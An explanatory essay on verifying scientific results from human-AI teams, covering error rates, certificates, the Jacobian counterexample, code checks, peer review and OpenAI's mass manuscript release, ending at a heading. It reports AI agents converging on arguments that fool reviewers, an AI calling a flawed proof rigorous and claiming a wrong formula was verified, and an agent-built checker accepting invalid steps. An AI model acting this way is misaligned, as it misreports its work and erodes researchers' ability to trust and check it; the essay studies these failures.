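# Verifying the scientific results of human-AI teams

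## What there is to verify, and the two ways a check can fail

Verification in research means finding out whether other people can rely on a claimed result. Referees do part of it when they review a manuscript for a journal, and other laboratories do part of it when they repeat an experiment. Researchers used to do much of it themselves before anyone else saw the result, because the work took months and they could hardly complete it without going over every step. Artificial intelligence has weakened that safeguard. Researchers now hand much of the reasoning, programming and writing to language models, which are AI systems that generate text and code, and to agents, which are language models that use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. The output can be correct and important, but it is possible that no person has read all of it.

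A human-AI team is one or more people who produce a result with substantial help from AI systems. The division of labour varies widely. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workbench on which a mathematician agrees a research question with a coordinating agent and can step in at any point while other agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of coding agents a statement of scope, access to papers and software, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping, but contributed no scientific ideas themselves. They point out that nobody can tell afterwards whether a result was a person's idea or the output of a prompt. Readers therefore need ways of checking results that do not depend on knowing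 who did what.

### Proofs, computations and claims about nature

Within a few weeks the Purdue agents had produced material for 45 papers and 8 programmes of laboratory experiments. This material contains mathematical proofs, computations and claims about nature, and each of these three types of result needs a quite different kind of check.

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from agreed starting points, the axioms, by steps of logic. Checking it requires only the argument, since no measurement could help. A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer program check every step. Lean is one such program, and mathematicians have adopted it quickly. Whether its verdicts are correct depends on a small part of the program, the kernel. The Purdue agents wrote Lean proofs for some of their results, including a disproof of a published conjecture in optimisation.

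A computation or data analysis supports a different kind of claim, namely that a given procedure, run on a given input, produces a given output. The natural check is reproduction, which means rerunning the original methods on the original data to see whether they give the reported numbers. A match shows that the procedure yields those numbers, but not that the procedure was sensible or was the one described in the paper. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) note in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that a statistics package produces estimates for the data and model it receives, and that its output cannot establish that these are the data and model the researchers describe.

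A claim about nature applies beyond any particular data set. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) argues that formal proof cannot settle such claims in general because the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not even consistent with each other. The claims have to be tested by observation or experiment. Replication tests the same claim with new data or a new experiment. It can overturn a result that reproduces perfectly, because rerunning the analysis repeats any errors in the measurements. The paper cites the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams, who announced in 1924 that he had confirmed the gravitational redshift, a stretching of light that general relativity predicts. His measurements and his theoretical assumptions were both faulty. Critics held the episode against Einstein's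 theory for decades, until later experiments corrected the mistake.

One sentence can contain two of these claims. The Purdue agents re-analysed published data on the Fischer–Tropsch process, which turns carbon monoxide and hydrogen into liquid fuels, and found about 1.9 times the reference output with a water-repelling polymer. The 1.9 figure is a claim about a computation, which anyone with the data can redo. The sentence also implies that the polymer would nearly double the output of another reactor, which is a claim about nature and needs a laboratory to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that nobody has run the experiments the agents proposed.

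### Accepting what is false, rejecting what is true

Suppose a colleague uses an AI system to make a schedule for a conference with 400 talks in parallel rooms, and assures the organiser that no speaker has to be in two places at once. In the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science, the prover supplies a claim with its support, and the verifier decides whether to accept it, with less time, computing power or knowledge than went into the claim. Here the colleague and the AI system together are the prover, and the organiser is the verifier.

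The organiser can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is accepting a false claim, for example by sending the schedule to the printer when a speaker has a clash. False rejection is rejecting a claim that is true and honestly supported, for example by sending the schedule back because the name Wei Zhang appears in two rooms at eleven o'clock, when it belongs to two different people.

Both errors have a rate. The soundness error of a check is the highest probability of false acceptance, whatever the prover does. If the organiser read only Monday's programme, they would catch some clashes in an average batch of schedules. But a schedule whose only clash falls on Tuesday would pass every time, so the soundness error is 1.

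Now suppose the organiser draws 40 of the 400 talks at random and looks for each speaker's name in the rest of the programme. This is a spot check, a check on a randomly chosen part of a result, and the day on which a clash falls no longer affects the chance of finding it. A single clash involves two talks, and the organiser misses it if neither is in the sample, which happens with probability (360/400) × (359/399), or about 81%. Further clashes only make a miss less likely, so the soundness error is about 81%. This is very high, but it is known, and the organiser can reduce it by drawing more talks.

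The completeness error is the probability of false rejection. An organiser could make the soundness error zero by rejecting every schedule, or the completeness error zero by accepting every schedule, so neither rate means much alone. Both can be very small at once. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) gives the two rates for six families of randomised checks on proofs by AI agents. In all six, the soundness error is below 2⁻²³, roughly one in eight million, and in five of them an honest prover with a true claim always passes.

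Those figures assume a verifier that, unlike a person, carries out every step exactly, as an algorithm does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore allows for a person misjudging even a prescribed check and for an honest language model failing to answer a fair question, and it bounds the two failures separately. It also distinguishes guarantees that hold against every strategy of the prover from error rates averaged over a set of tasks. The organiser who reads only Monday's programme might have a low average error rate but would have no guarantee.

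The definitions do not quite cover what happened with software built by the Purdue agents. The software produced lower bounds for optimisation problems, each with a certificate, a short object that lets anyone confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 bounds passed a recheck, and a fresh run brought the number to 203. Nobody showed any of the bounds to be false. Strictly speaking, this was not a false acceptance, because the checker had accepted bad support for claims that may well be true. The fault is still serious, because a program that accepts invalid steps cannot be relied on to reject a false claim.

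### Honest mistakes and errors that look convincing

An honest mistake is one that its maker failed to notice, such as a dropped minus sign or a mistyped date. Where it occurs doesn't depend on how the verifier will check the work. Other errors reach the verifier because they look convincing, and the less convincing versions were eliminated earlier.

Suppose a reviewer catches nine flawed arguments in ten, and a claim is false, so every argument for it has a flaw somewhere. A single argument gets past the reviewer with probability 10%. If an AI system rewrites the argument after each rejection and resubmits it, and every version has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of twenty gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before. Independence is a simplification, but a system that uses the reviewer's objections would presumably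 need fewer attempts.

Zheng and colleagues observed what they call reviewer-pleasing bias in their own system, where some agents write arguments and others review them. When an agent cannot repair an argument but still has to satisfy the reviewer, its revisions sometimes converge on a text whose errors the reviewer can no longer detect. The researchers describe this as relatively rare, and add that people also have trouble finding the errors in such arguments.

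The problem can arise without anyone intending to deceive. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that generative AI optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory output rather than for the property that the appearance should indicate. This makes the cues that experienced readers depend on less reliable. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, lists several, including the quality of the exposition, the handling of edge cases and the plausibility of a claim given known results. These cues are at least loosely connected with care when the author is human, but the connection is much weaker for language models. Zheng and colleagues noticed that mathematicians tend to take good typesetting as a sign of rigour, while language models produce flawless typesetting whether or not the argument holds. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom Kontorovich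 quotes, feels less motivated to read a paper properly when its author is "something who believed that what they are writing is plausible".

People also select for errors that reviewers miss. Authors revise until the referee stops objecting, and researchers have been known to try one analysis after another until something striking turns up. This is a reason to distrust some human papers, but a person may manage a few rounds in a year, while an AI agent can manage twenty in an afternoon. A reviewer's success rate on honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well the same reviewer will do on text that has already been through such a loop. The soundness error is safer to use because its definition assumes the worst about the prover.

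### Four questions behind one word

Asking whether a result is verified can mean asking whether the claim is correct, whether it is the claim that somebody meant, whether it is new, or whether anyone understands it. The errors of provers and verifiers concern correctness. A claim can pass a perfect check of correctness and still be unintended, already known, or understood by no one.

The question of meaning arises because people state claims in words and programs check something else. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim in the paper, the artefact (the formal theorem, script or simulation that actually runs) and the verdict that the tool returns. A good tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but not the step from claim to artefact. In formal proofs, statement fidelity is whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. A data analysis can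 fail in the same way if the script uses a different sample or exclusion rule from the one the paper describes. Sometimes the claim is ambiguous and a person has to choose a reading. "The largest value is 0.37" may mean exactly 0.37 or 0.37 after rounding, and one reading can be true while the other is false. The conference organiser could have the same problem if "no clashes" was meant to cover session chairs as well as speakers.

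Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that a result counts as "new" if nobody found it in the literature within reach at the time, so it can stop being new when a closed archive opens. Their agents' searches showed that some of the agents' own results were already known, and those were no longer counted as contributions. Novelty is decisive for credit but matters much less for trust. A rediscovery may even be reassuring, since someone else reached the same answer, provided the model had not learned that answer in training.

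The remaining thing to verify is whether people understand the result. Tao reports that websites that collect open mathematical problems already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, that in many cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for them, and that several of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) proposes calling a finding "verified" if someone has checked its correctness by methods the community accepts, and calling a verified finding "understood" if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. A finding can be verified but not understood even when a person does the checking, because a mathematician can agree with every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem holds.

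People disagree about what to do with results that are verified but not understood. Tao would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it, and would not publish a result whose authors cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Heidari and Mohseni would admit it to the record, labelled as verified but not understood, and let people act on it meanwhile, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century, and still use lithium, without a complete account of how they work. The choice depends largely on what the record is for. Someone deciding whether to rely on a result needs it to be correct and to be the claim that was meant, so the label seems enough. A community that wants to learn from its results has reason to ask for more. Understanding also matters to those who only want to rely on a result, because people who can explain it are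 better placed to notice when it stops working.

### More results than readers

arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The monthly number doubled in eight years and then nearly doubled again in two. Since 1 October 2026 each author may submit at most two new papers a month, a limit that Boboris calls a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put the October total at 42,152, a new record. The cap restricts what one person can post and not how many people post. The totals are no measure of AI output either, since Boboris names AI tools only as one thing that is helping to drive the rise.

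Reading has not sped up to match. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that reviewing the 53 items their agents had produced in a few weeks would take one person, working full time, about 160 working days, or more than seven months, at three days per item. They think the estimate is more likely too low than too high. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

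Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. Kontorovich would not rely on it, because finding the flawed paper means reading all 100, and holds that even 99.999% accuracy would not change this. This is a strong objection to trusting a source on its average record. If each of 1,000 steps in an argument is independently 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 0.004% chance of being right. Checking each claim is different from relying on an average record. If each of the 1,000 steps had passed a check with a soundness error of 2⁻²³, the probability that any false step had passed would be at most about 1 in 8,400, and most people would build on that result.

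A verifier therefore has two main routes. The first is to check the result in person. An unaided check is one that a competent person carries out without AI, using ordinary time, training and tools. A good certificate can make even the result of an enormous search checkable in this way. The second route is to accept the result at a known error rate, without following all of it, and to ask whether that rate is low enough for the purpose. The answer depends on the decision threshold, which is how probable a claim must be before acting on it is worth the risk. An organiser who would only have to move one talk can set a far lower threshold than a hospital that is about to change a dose.

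## Results that a person can check without AI

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the example of Sudoku. Solving a puzzle takes many attempts, because the solver has to try digits until they all fit the constraints, but checking a filled grid takes one pass along the rows, columns and boxes. The filled grid is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but an ordinary computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second. In both cases, checking is faster because it doesn't involve going through the candidates that fail.

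A certificate protects the verifier even when the prover keeps trying. No grid satisfies all the rules of an unsolvable Sudoku, so the soundness error (the chance of accepting a false claim) is zero if the verifier applies the rules correctly. An AI system therefore gains nothing by resubmitting twenty times, though twenty attempts would greatly help it get past a reviewer who judges an argument by reading it. A certificate also differs from an endorsement, which is only evidence that someone else has checked the result, and from an explanation. For example, the two prime factors of a huge number confirm that it is composite without explaining why.

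NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For example, whether 400 talks fit into ten rooms over three days without a clash is a question in NP, and a timetable that works is the certificate. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers can be checked quickly but not found quickly, though nobody has proved this. The definition of NP doesn't guarantee certificates for "no" answers, so if no timetable works, there may be no short way to show it.

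### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, posted on the social network X a line of algebra that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Alpöge thanked Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 for working on the problem.

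The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks small volumes around a point, with a minus sign if it also mirrors them. If this factor is not zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places, so someone who knows roughly where a point started can work out its exact starting position from where it landed. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map with the same non-zero determinant everywhere can always be undone by another polynomial map. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) summarises the conjecture as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

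A map that sends two different points to the same place cannot be undone, because the output no longer determines the input. A counterexample therefore needs a constant non-zero determinant and a pair of points that collide, and a reader can test the two properties separately. Alpöge's map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns three numbers, here called a, b and c:

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

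b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A person can check the collision by hand in a few minutes. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, which leaves a = z = −1/4, b = 0 and c = 0. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then a = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map therefore sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), and it also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) there.

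The determinant takes about a page. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, obtains it as a product of simple factors by splitting the map into stages, since the determinants of successive maps multiply. Two stages are enough. Write u = 1 + xy and g = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Multiplying out confirms that, wherever x is not zero,

a = (u + u² − gu³)/x², b = (2 + 4u − 3gu²)/x, c = gx.

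The first stage goes from (x, y, z) to (x, g, u), and its determinant is x³. The second goes from (x, g, u) to (a, b, c). Its determinant comes from the nine rates of change:

| | as x changes | as g changes | as u changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2(u + u² − gu³)/x³ | −u³/x² | (1 + 2u − 3gu²)/x² |
| b | −(2 + 4u − 3gu²)/x² | −3u²/x | (4 − 6gu)/x |
| c | g | x | 0 |

Expanding along the bottom row gives

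(3gu² + 2gu³ − 3g²u⁴)/x³ − (2 + 3gu² + 2gu³ − 3g²u⁴)/x³ = −2/x³.

The product of the two stages is x³ × (−2/x³) = −2. This argument skips the points where x = 0, but the determinant is a polynomial, and a polynomial that equals −2 everywhere else equals −2 there too. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) write out the nine rates of change in x, y and z in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using the language of Isabelle, a proof-checking program. A reader can use these to avoid the substitution.

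A second argument shows that the map has no polynomial inverse, without using the colliding points. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) points out that c factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If a polynomial inverse existed, substituting it into c would give a single variable, which cannot be the product of two non-constant polynomials.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao counts 1,329 coefficients of the determinant that have to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, and concludes that brute force was very unlikely to succeed. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, later reached essentially the same map without AI by making the simplest choice at each step. That work started from Alpöge's example, however, and took from it the idea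 of looking for a third component that factors.

The check also did not explain why the result holds. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one can confirm the map is correct "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao supplied much of the explanation within two days. A cubic polynomial that is a product of three linear factors can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which factor stands alone. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one is therefore three-to-one. But as long as the two share no root, one can still tell which root belongs to which polynomial after a small change to the product, so the multiplication is locally reversible. Alpöge's map is this multiplication, restricted and written in suitable coordinates, but Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric account of why those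 coordinates exist.

### One object or every case

The Jacobian conjecture was a claim about every polynomial map, so one map was enough to refute it, and a student can check that disproof in an afternoon. Supporting the conjecture was much harder, because a proof had to cover every map. According to SciTechDaily, the prominent twentieth-century mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who announced proofs, and readers found subtle errors in each. In two dimensions, Tzuong-Tsieng Moh confirmed the conjecture for all maps of degree up to 100, but that leaves infinitely many degrees untested, and the two-dimensional case is still open.

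Some claims about all cases have short certificates. For example, if two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares cannot be covered with dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. The number of possible arrangements is enormous, but one observation rules them all out. Every domino covers one black and one white square, and the two missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other.

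A result may not have a short certificate, meaning evidence that a person can check quickly. Suppose a conference organiser is told that no timetable fits 400 talks into nine rooms. The reason might be brief, for example that ten speakers are all available only on Monday at nine. But every arrangement might fail for a different reason, and then the only known evidence may be a record of the whole search. Most computer scientists expect that some true claims of this kind have no short certificate. Readers of a proof never have to repeat the search that found it, but a 300-page proof is a certificate only in a weak sense, because a person may need months to check it.

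### What an unaided check requires

The Jacobian counterexample is a nearly ideal case for checking a result without AI, which is partly why it makes such checking look easier than it usually is.

A claim has to be stated exactly before anyone checks it. Alpöge's post opened with "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false", which is right for Keller's conjecture because that covers every dimension. A reader thinking of the two-dimensional version, which Ludwig Kraus had stated in 1884, would have concluded more than the post showed. The formula removed the ambiguity because people checked a determinant and a few points, and nobody could change those to answer an objection.

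The argument also has to be short or divisible into parts that a person can judge separately. *The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026) describes extending a set of error formulas for Hermite quadrature, which estimates an integral from a function's values and derivatives at two endpoints. Two students had worked on the problem by hand for about ten weeks. When Bui-Thanh asked an AI system to check one of their proofs, it praised the proof as rigorous and correct. Bui-Thanh found this suspicious and asked it to work through the algebra of each step. The resulting list sped up the review considerably because, unlike the first reply, it gave a person individual steps to confirm or reject.

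Comparing a result with a known answer can expose an error without anyone following the derivation. In the same project, an AI system produced a general formula for integrating by parts repeatedly and said it had verified the formula thoroughly, but the formula was missing factorials. A single known integral is enough to catch a mistake like this. The integral of x from 0 to 1 is 1/2, and integrating by parts twice gives 1 − 1/2. Without the factorial, the second term is 1 and the answer is 0. Bui-Thanh could also compare the AI system's solutions for the two smallest cases with the students' results, and they matched. That match is weaker evidence than an independent one would be, because the system had already seen the students' solutions. For the next two cases, no earlier answer existed, so Bui-Thanh had to verify the solutions directly.

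The knowledge a reader needs depends more on the check than on the field. Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can confirm Alpöge's map, even if they could not follow the research literature on the conjecture, but finding the error in one of the failed proofs took a specialist. It helps if whoever publishes a result describes the check and the knowledge it requires, because a reader without that knowledge may otherwise follow the steps without understanding them and be reassured without good reason.

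Having enough time to check a result is the condition that AI has disrupted most. Several mathematicians confirmed the Jacobian counterexample within days. But Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed that each item their agents produced would take three days to check, and at that rate one person would need more than eight years to check the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Dividing a result into parts lets several readers share the work, or lets one reader check a random sample, but both approaches still take human reading time.

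### Checking code that an AI system wrote

Most scientists who use AI for research ask it for scripts, never for theorems, and they can rarely tell from a script's output whether the script is correct. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, most of them at American universities. Each account described one task and how the respondent had judged the result. Respondents ran the code in 52.8% of the accounts. The next most common checks were inspecting the output, reading the code and looking at plots, while 3% of accounts mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. These are recollections, and respondents may have done more than they wrote down. The most worrying finding is that respondents' confidence in their own evaluation had no reliable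 association with the kind of check they reported. It was associated instead with their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

A program that runs may still give wrong results, so scientists compare its output with known values, test it in limiting cases where theory fixes the answer, and write a second implementation that uses a different method. For example, a physicist might ask an AI system for a program that computes the period of a one-metre pendulum, the time it takes to swing back and forth. For tiny swings the period is about 2.01 seconds, a textbook value. As the starting angle approaches 180 degrees, where the pendulum is balanced upside down, the period grows without limit. For angles in between, the exact formula uses a special function called an elliptic integral, which a program normally takes from a software library.

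Two mistakes are easy to make here. The program may leave the angle in degrees when the sine function takes radians, or it may pass the library a quantity called the modulus when the library takes its square, since both conventions are common. The table gives the period in seconds for the correct program and for each mistake.

| Starting angle | Correct | Angle left in degrees | Modulus not squared |
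|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 90° | 2.37 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| 180° | no limit | 2.88 | no limit |

Checking the known value at 0° reveals neither mistake, and checking the limiting case at 180° reveals only the first. To catch both, the physicist can write a few lines of code that follow the pendulum in small time steps, a crude method that uses no elliptic integral, and compare the two programs at 90°. An error would go unnoticed only if both programs failed in the same way. This is a reason for the physicist to write the second program personally, or at least to dictate its method. Bui-Thanh noticed that two AI systems gave slightly different proofs of one statement in identical notation, and took this as a possible sign that they had trained on similar data. Two programs from similar models may contain the same error for the same reason.

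These checks work only if someone knows at least one value in advance. O'Brien and colleagues observe that scientists often write code to explore data or to simulate systems they cannot observe directly, so they do not know what a correct result should look like. Often they can then compare the program only with limiting cases, which test it at the edges of its range, away from where they want to use it.

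### Evaluation and generation

Whether checking is generally easier than producing matters beyond mathematics, because some plans for making AI safe depend on checking being easier. In December 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He planned to have AI systems do much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

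1. In many fields, judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.
2. Alignment research is one of these fields.
3. People do not have to solve every alignment problem themselves. They only need to align a system that can make more progress on the rest than they can.
4. So people can leave the production of alignment research to AI systems and concentrate on judging it.

The general claim that checking work is easier than doing it has exceptions, as Leike acknowledges in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. For example, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But confirming a reported software bug is easier than finding it, and Leike holds that academic research as a whole is also easier to check than to do. For people to check a result without AI, checking must also be easy enough for the people available, since it can be ten times easier than the original work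 and still be too hard for everyone.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that solutions are not always easier to verify than to generate. Wentworth attributes the intuition that they are to a biased sample, because people think of problems in NP, which is by definition the class whose solutions are easy to verify. Outside NP, verification can be harder than generation. For example, writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

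One reply is that a verifier doesn't have to judge every program. Someone who asks for a program that stops, and receives one whose behaviour is obscure, can ask for a simpler one. This works when the prover can supply one, and mathematicians do the same when they ask an author to clarify a step. But it changes the claim, because the verifier now relies on the prover to supply work that is easy to judge, instead of judging whatever arrives.

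Ordinary purchases raise a similar disagreement. A buyer can't tell which refrigerator will break down in six years, and someone who commissions an app can't easily tell whether the code has security holes, since even stating precisely what "secure" means may take as much work as writing the code. Defenders of Leike's premise answer that it claims only that checking is easier than building. The buyer may miss flaws, but would find it even harder to build a better refrigerator. That seems right about refrigerators, but this weaker premise doesn't support the conclusion, because people who rely on AI research could miss flaws that matter even if checking the research is easier than doing it.

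The objection most relevant to AI is that selecting research for looking promising to a human reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer, as a commenter argued in a discussion of another essay by Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. The same pressure to look promising produces the reviewer-pleasing arguments that Zheng and colleagues saw in their mathematical agents. People disagree about how strong this pressure is, and it may not be equally strong everywhere. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* starts from the observation that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and treats this difference as central to deciding what to automate.

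When a result comes with a certificate, even a persuasive author can't get a false claim accepted, because a false claim has no valid certificate. A verifier could therefore accept only results with short certificates. That policy would have excluded every failed proof of the Jacobian conjecture before July 2026, and it would have accepted Alpöge's map. But it would also exclude a correct proof of the two-dimensional case if the shortest one ran to 300 pages.

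## Where human review falls short

Most research results have no short certificate that would let someone check them quickly, so someone has to read the clinical trial, the 300-page proof or the plan for making AI systems safer and look for mistakes. In experiments with planted errors, referees missed most of the serious mistakes even in a single paper of ordinary length. AI makes reviewing harder, because results now arrive faster than anyone can read them and one argument can run to more than a thousand pages. Researchers also use AI on questions where experts don't agree on what a correct answer would look like.

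### How many errors referees find

Researchers usually test peer review by planting errors in a paper, sending it to reviewers and counting how many errors they report. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. The 221 who replied commented on an average of about two. Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger trial at the same journal, described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They sent 607 reviewers three papers with nine major errors in each. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training some of them after the first paper made little difference.

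These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. However, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and so would have let the paper through, found fewer errors than the rest. Adding reviewers helps, but less than it would if each reviewer's chance of finding an error were independent. With three independent reviewers who each had a 30% chance of finding an error, all three would miss it 34% of the time. But some errors are harder to spot than others, so an error that one reviewer misses is more likely than average to be missed by the next.

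AI reviewers did badly at first. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers with one deliberate error in each, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son and colleagues, 2025) used 83 real papers containing 91 errors serious enough to need a correction or a retraction. The best model of the time found 21% of them, and only 6% of the errors it reported were among the 91. A later checker built on GPT-5 did much better on a narrower task, finding mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables in published papers about AI (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *To Err Is Human*). Experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%, though most were minor.

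An AI reviewer can be useful even if nobody trusts its judgement. When it reports that a formula lacks a minus sign, a person can check the claim by looking at the formula. A report of no errors can't be checked this way, because the reader can't tell whether the paper has none or the reviewer missed them.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased internal model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro,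 the company's premium service. At three working days per manuscript, the estimate that Gusev and Bernal Neira used for their own agents' output, a person would need nearly six working days to read the average family of about two manuscripts.

Many of the results are important. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release covers 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest, and that OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 results are counterexamples, which can be quick to check. It took a student an afternoon to check the one that disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Most of the others are general proofs, which a person has to read or a computer has to check.

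OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 127 problems, or 34%. OpenAI has promised to keep adding formal proofs, so the two counts may come from different days. The company describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that some results without a formal proof may contain errors.

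The first errors were found within a day of the manuscripts' release. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating one obsolete citation. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) notes that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

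Accounts differ on who found the errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI found them in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. OpenAI could have done the audit before publishing if it took only a day, but if outsiders found the errors, that supports publishing early. At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals and, citing The Conversation, added that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose flaws invalidated their conclusions.

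Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) have been withdrawn, but that is a poor guide to how many are wrong, because nobody knows how many have been read carefully. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty number theory manuscripts. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which cites New Scientist and does not specify whether the one was among the seven. Buzzard expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

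thezvi argues that the model must be good at checking its own work, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have surfaced. This is convincing for the most famous results, such as a much stronger restriction on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, because many specialists have a reason to examine them. It is much less convincing for a narrow result that interests perhaps five people, none of whom may have opened the file.

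The number of failed attempts also affects how many published results are likely to be wrong. According to thezvi, the standard prompt told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. Suppose it wrote a proof for all 4,000 problems, and a filter kept every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. If 372 results survived, about 335 would be correct and 37 wrong, so about one published result in ten would be false. The proportion would be much lower if the model gave up on most of the problems it could not solve. A Lean proof removes this doubt about a result's correctness. For the other results, outsiders can't do the calculation, because OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed on. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well.

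Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suspects that readers will find more errors and thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would have made better use of the few available readers, who could have started by working out what the verified results mean without wondering whether each one might be withdrawn the next day.

### Proofs of a thousand pages

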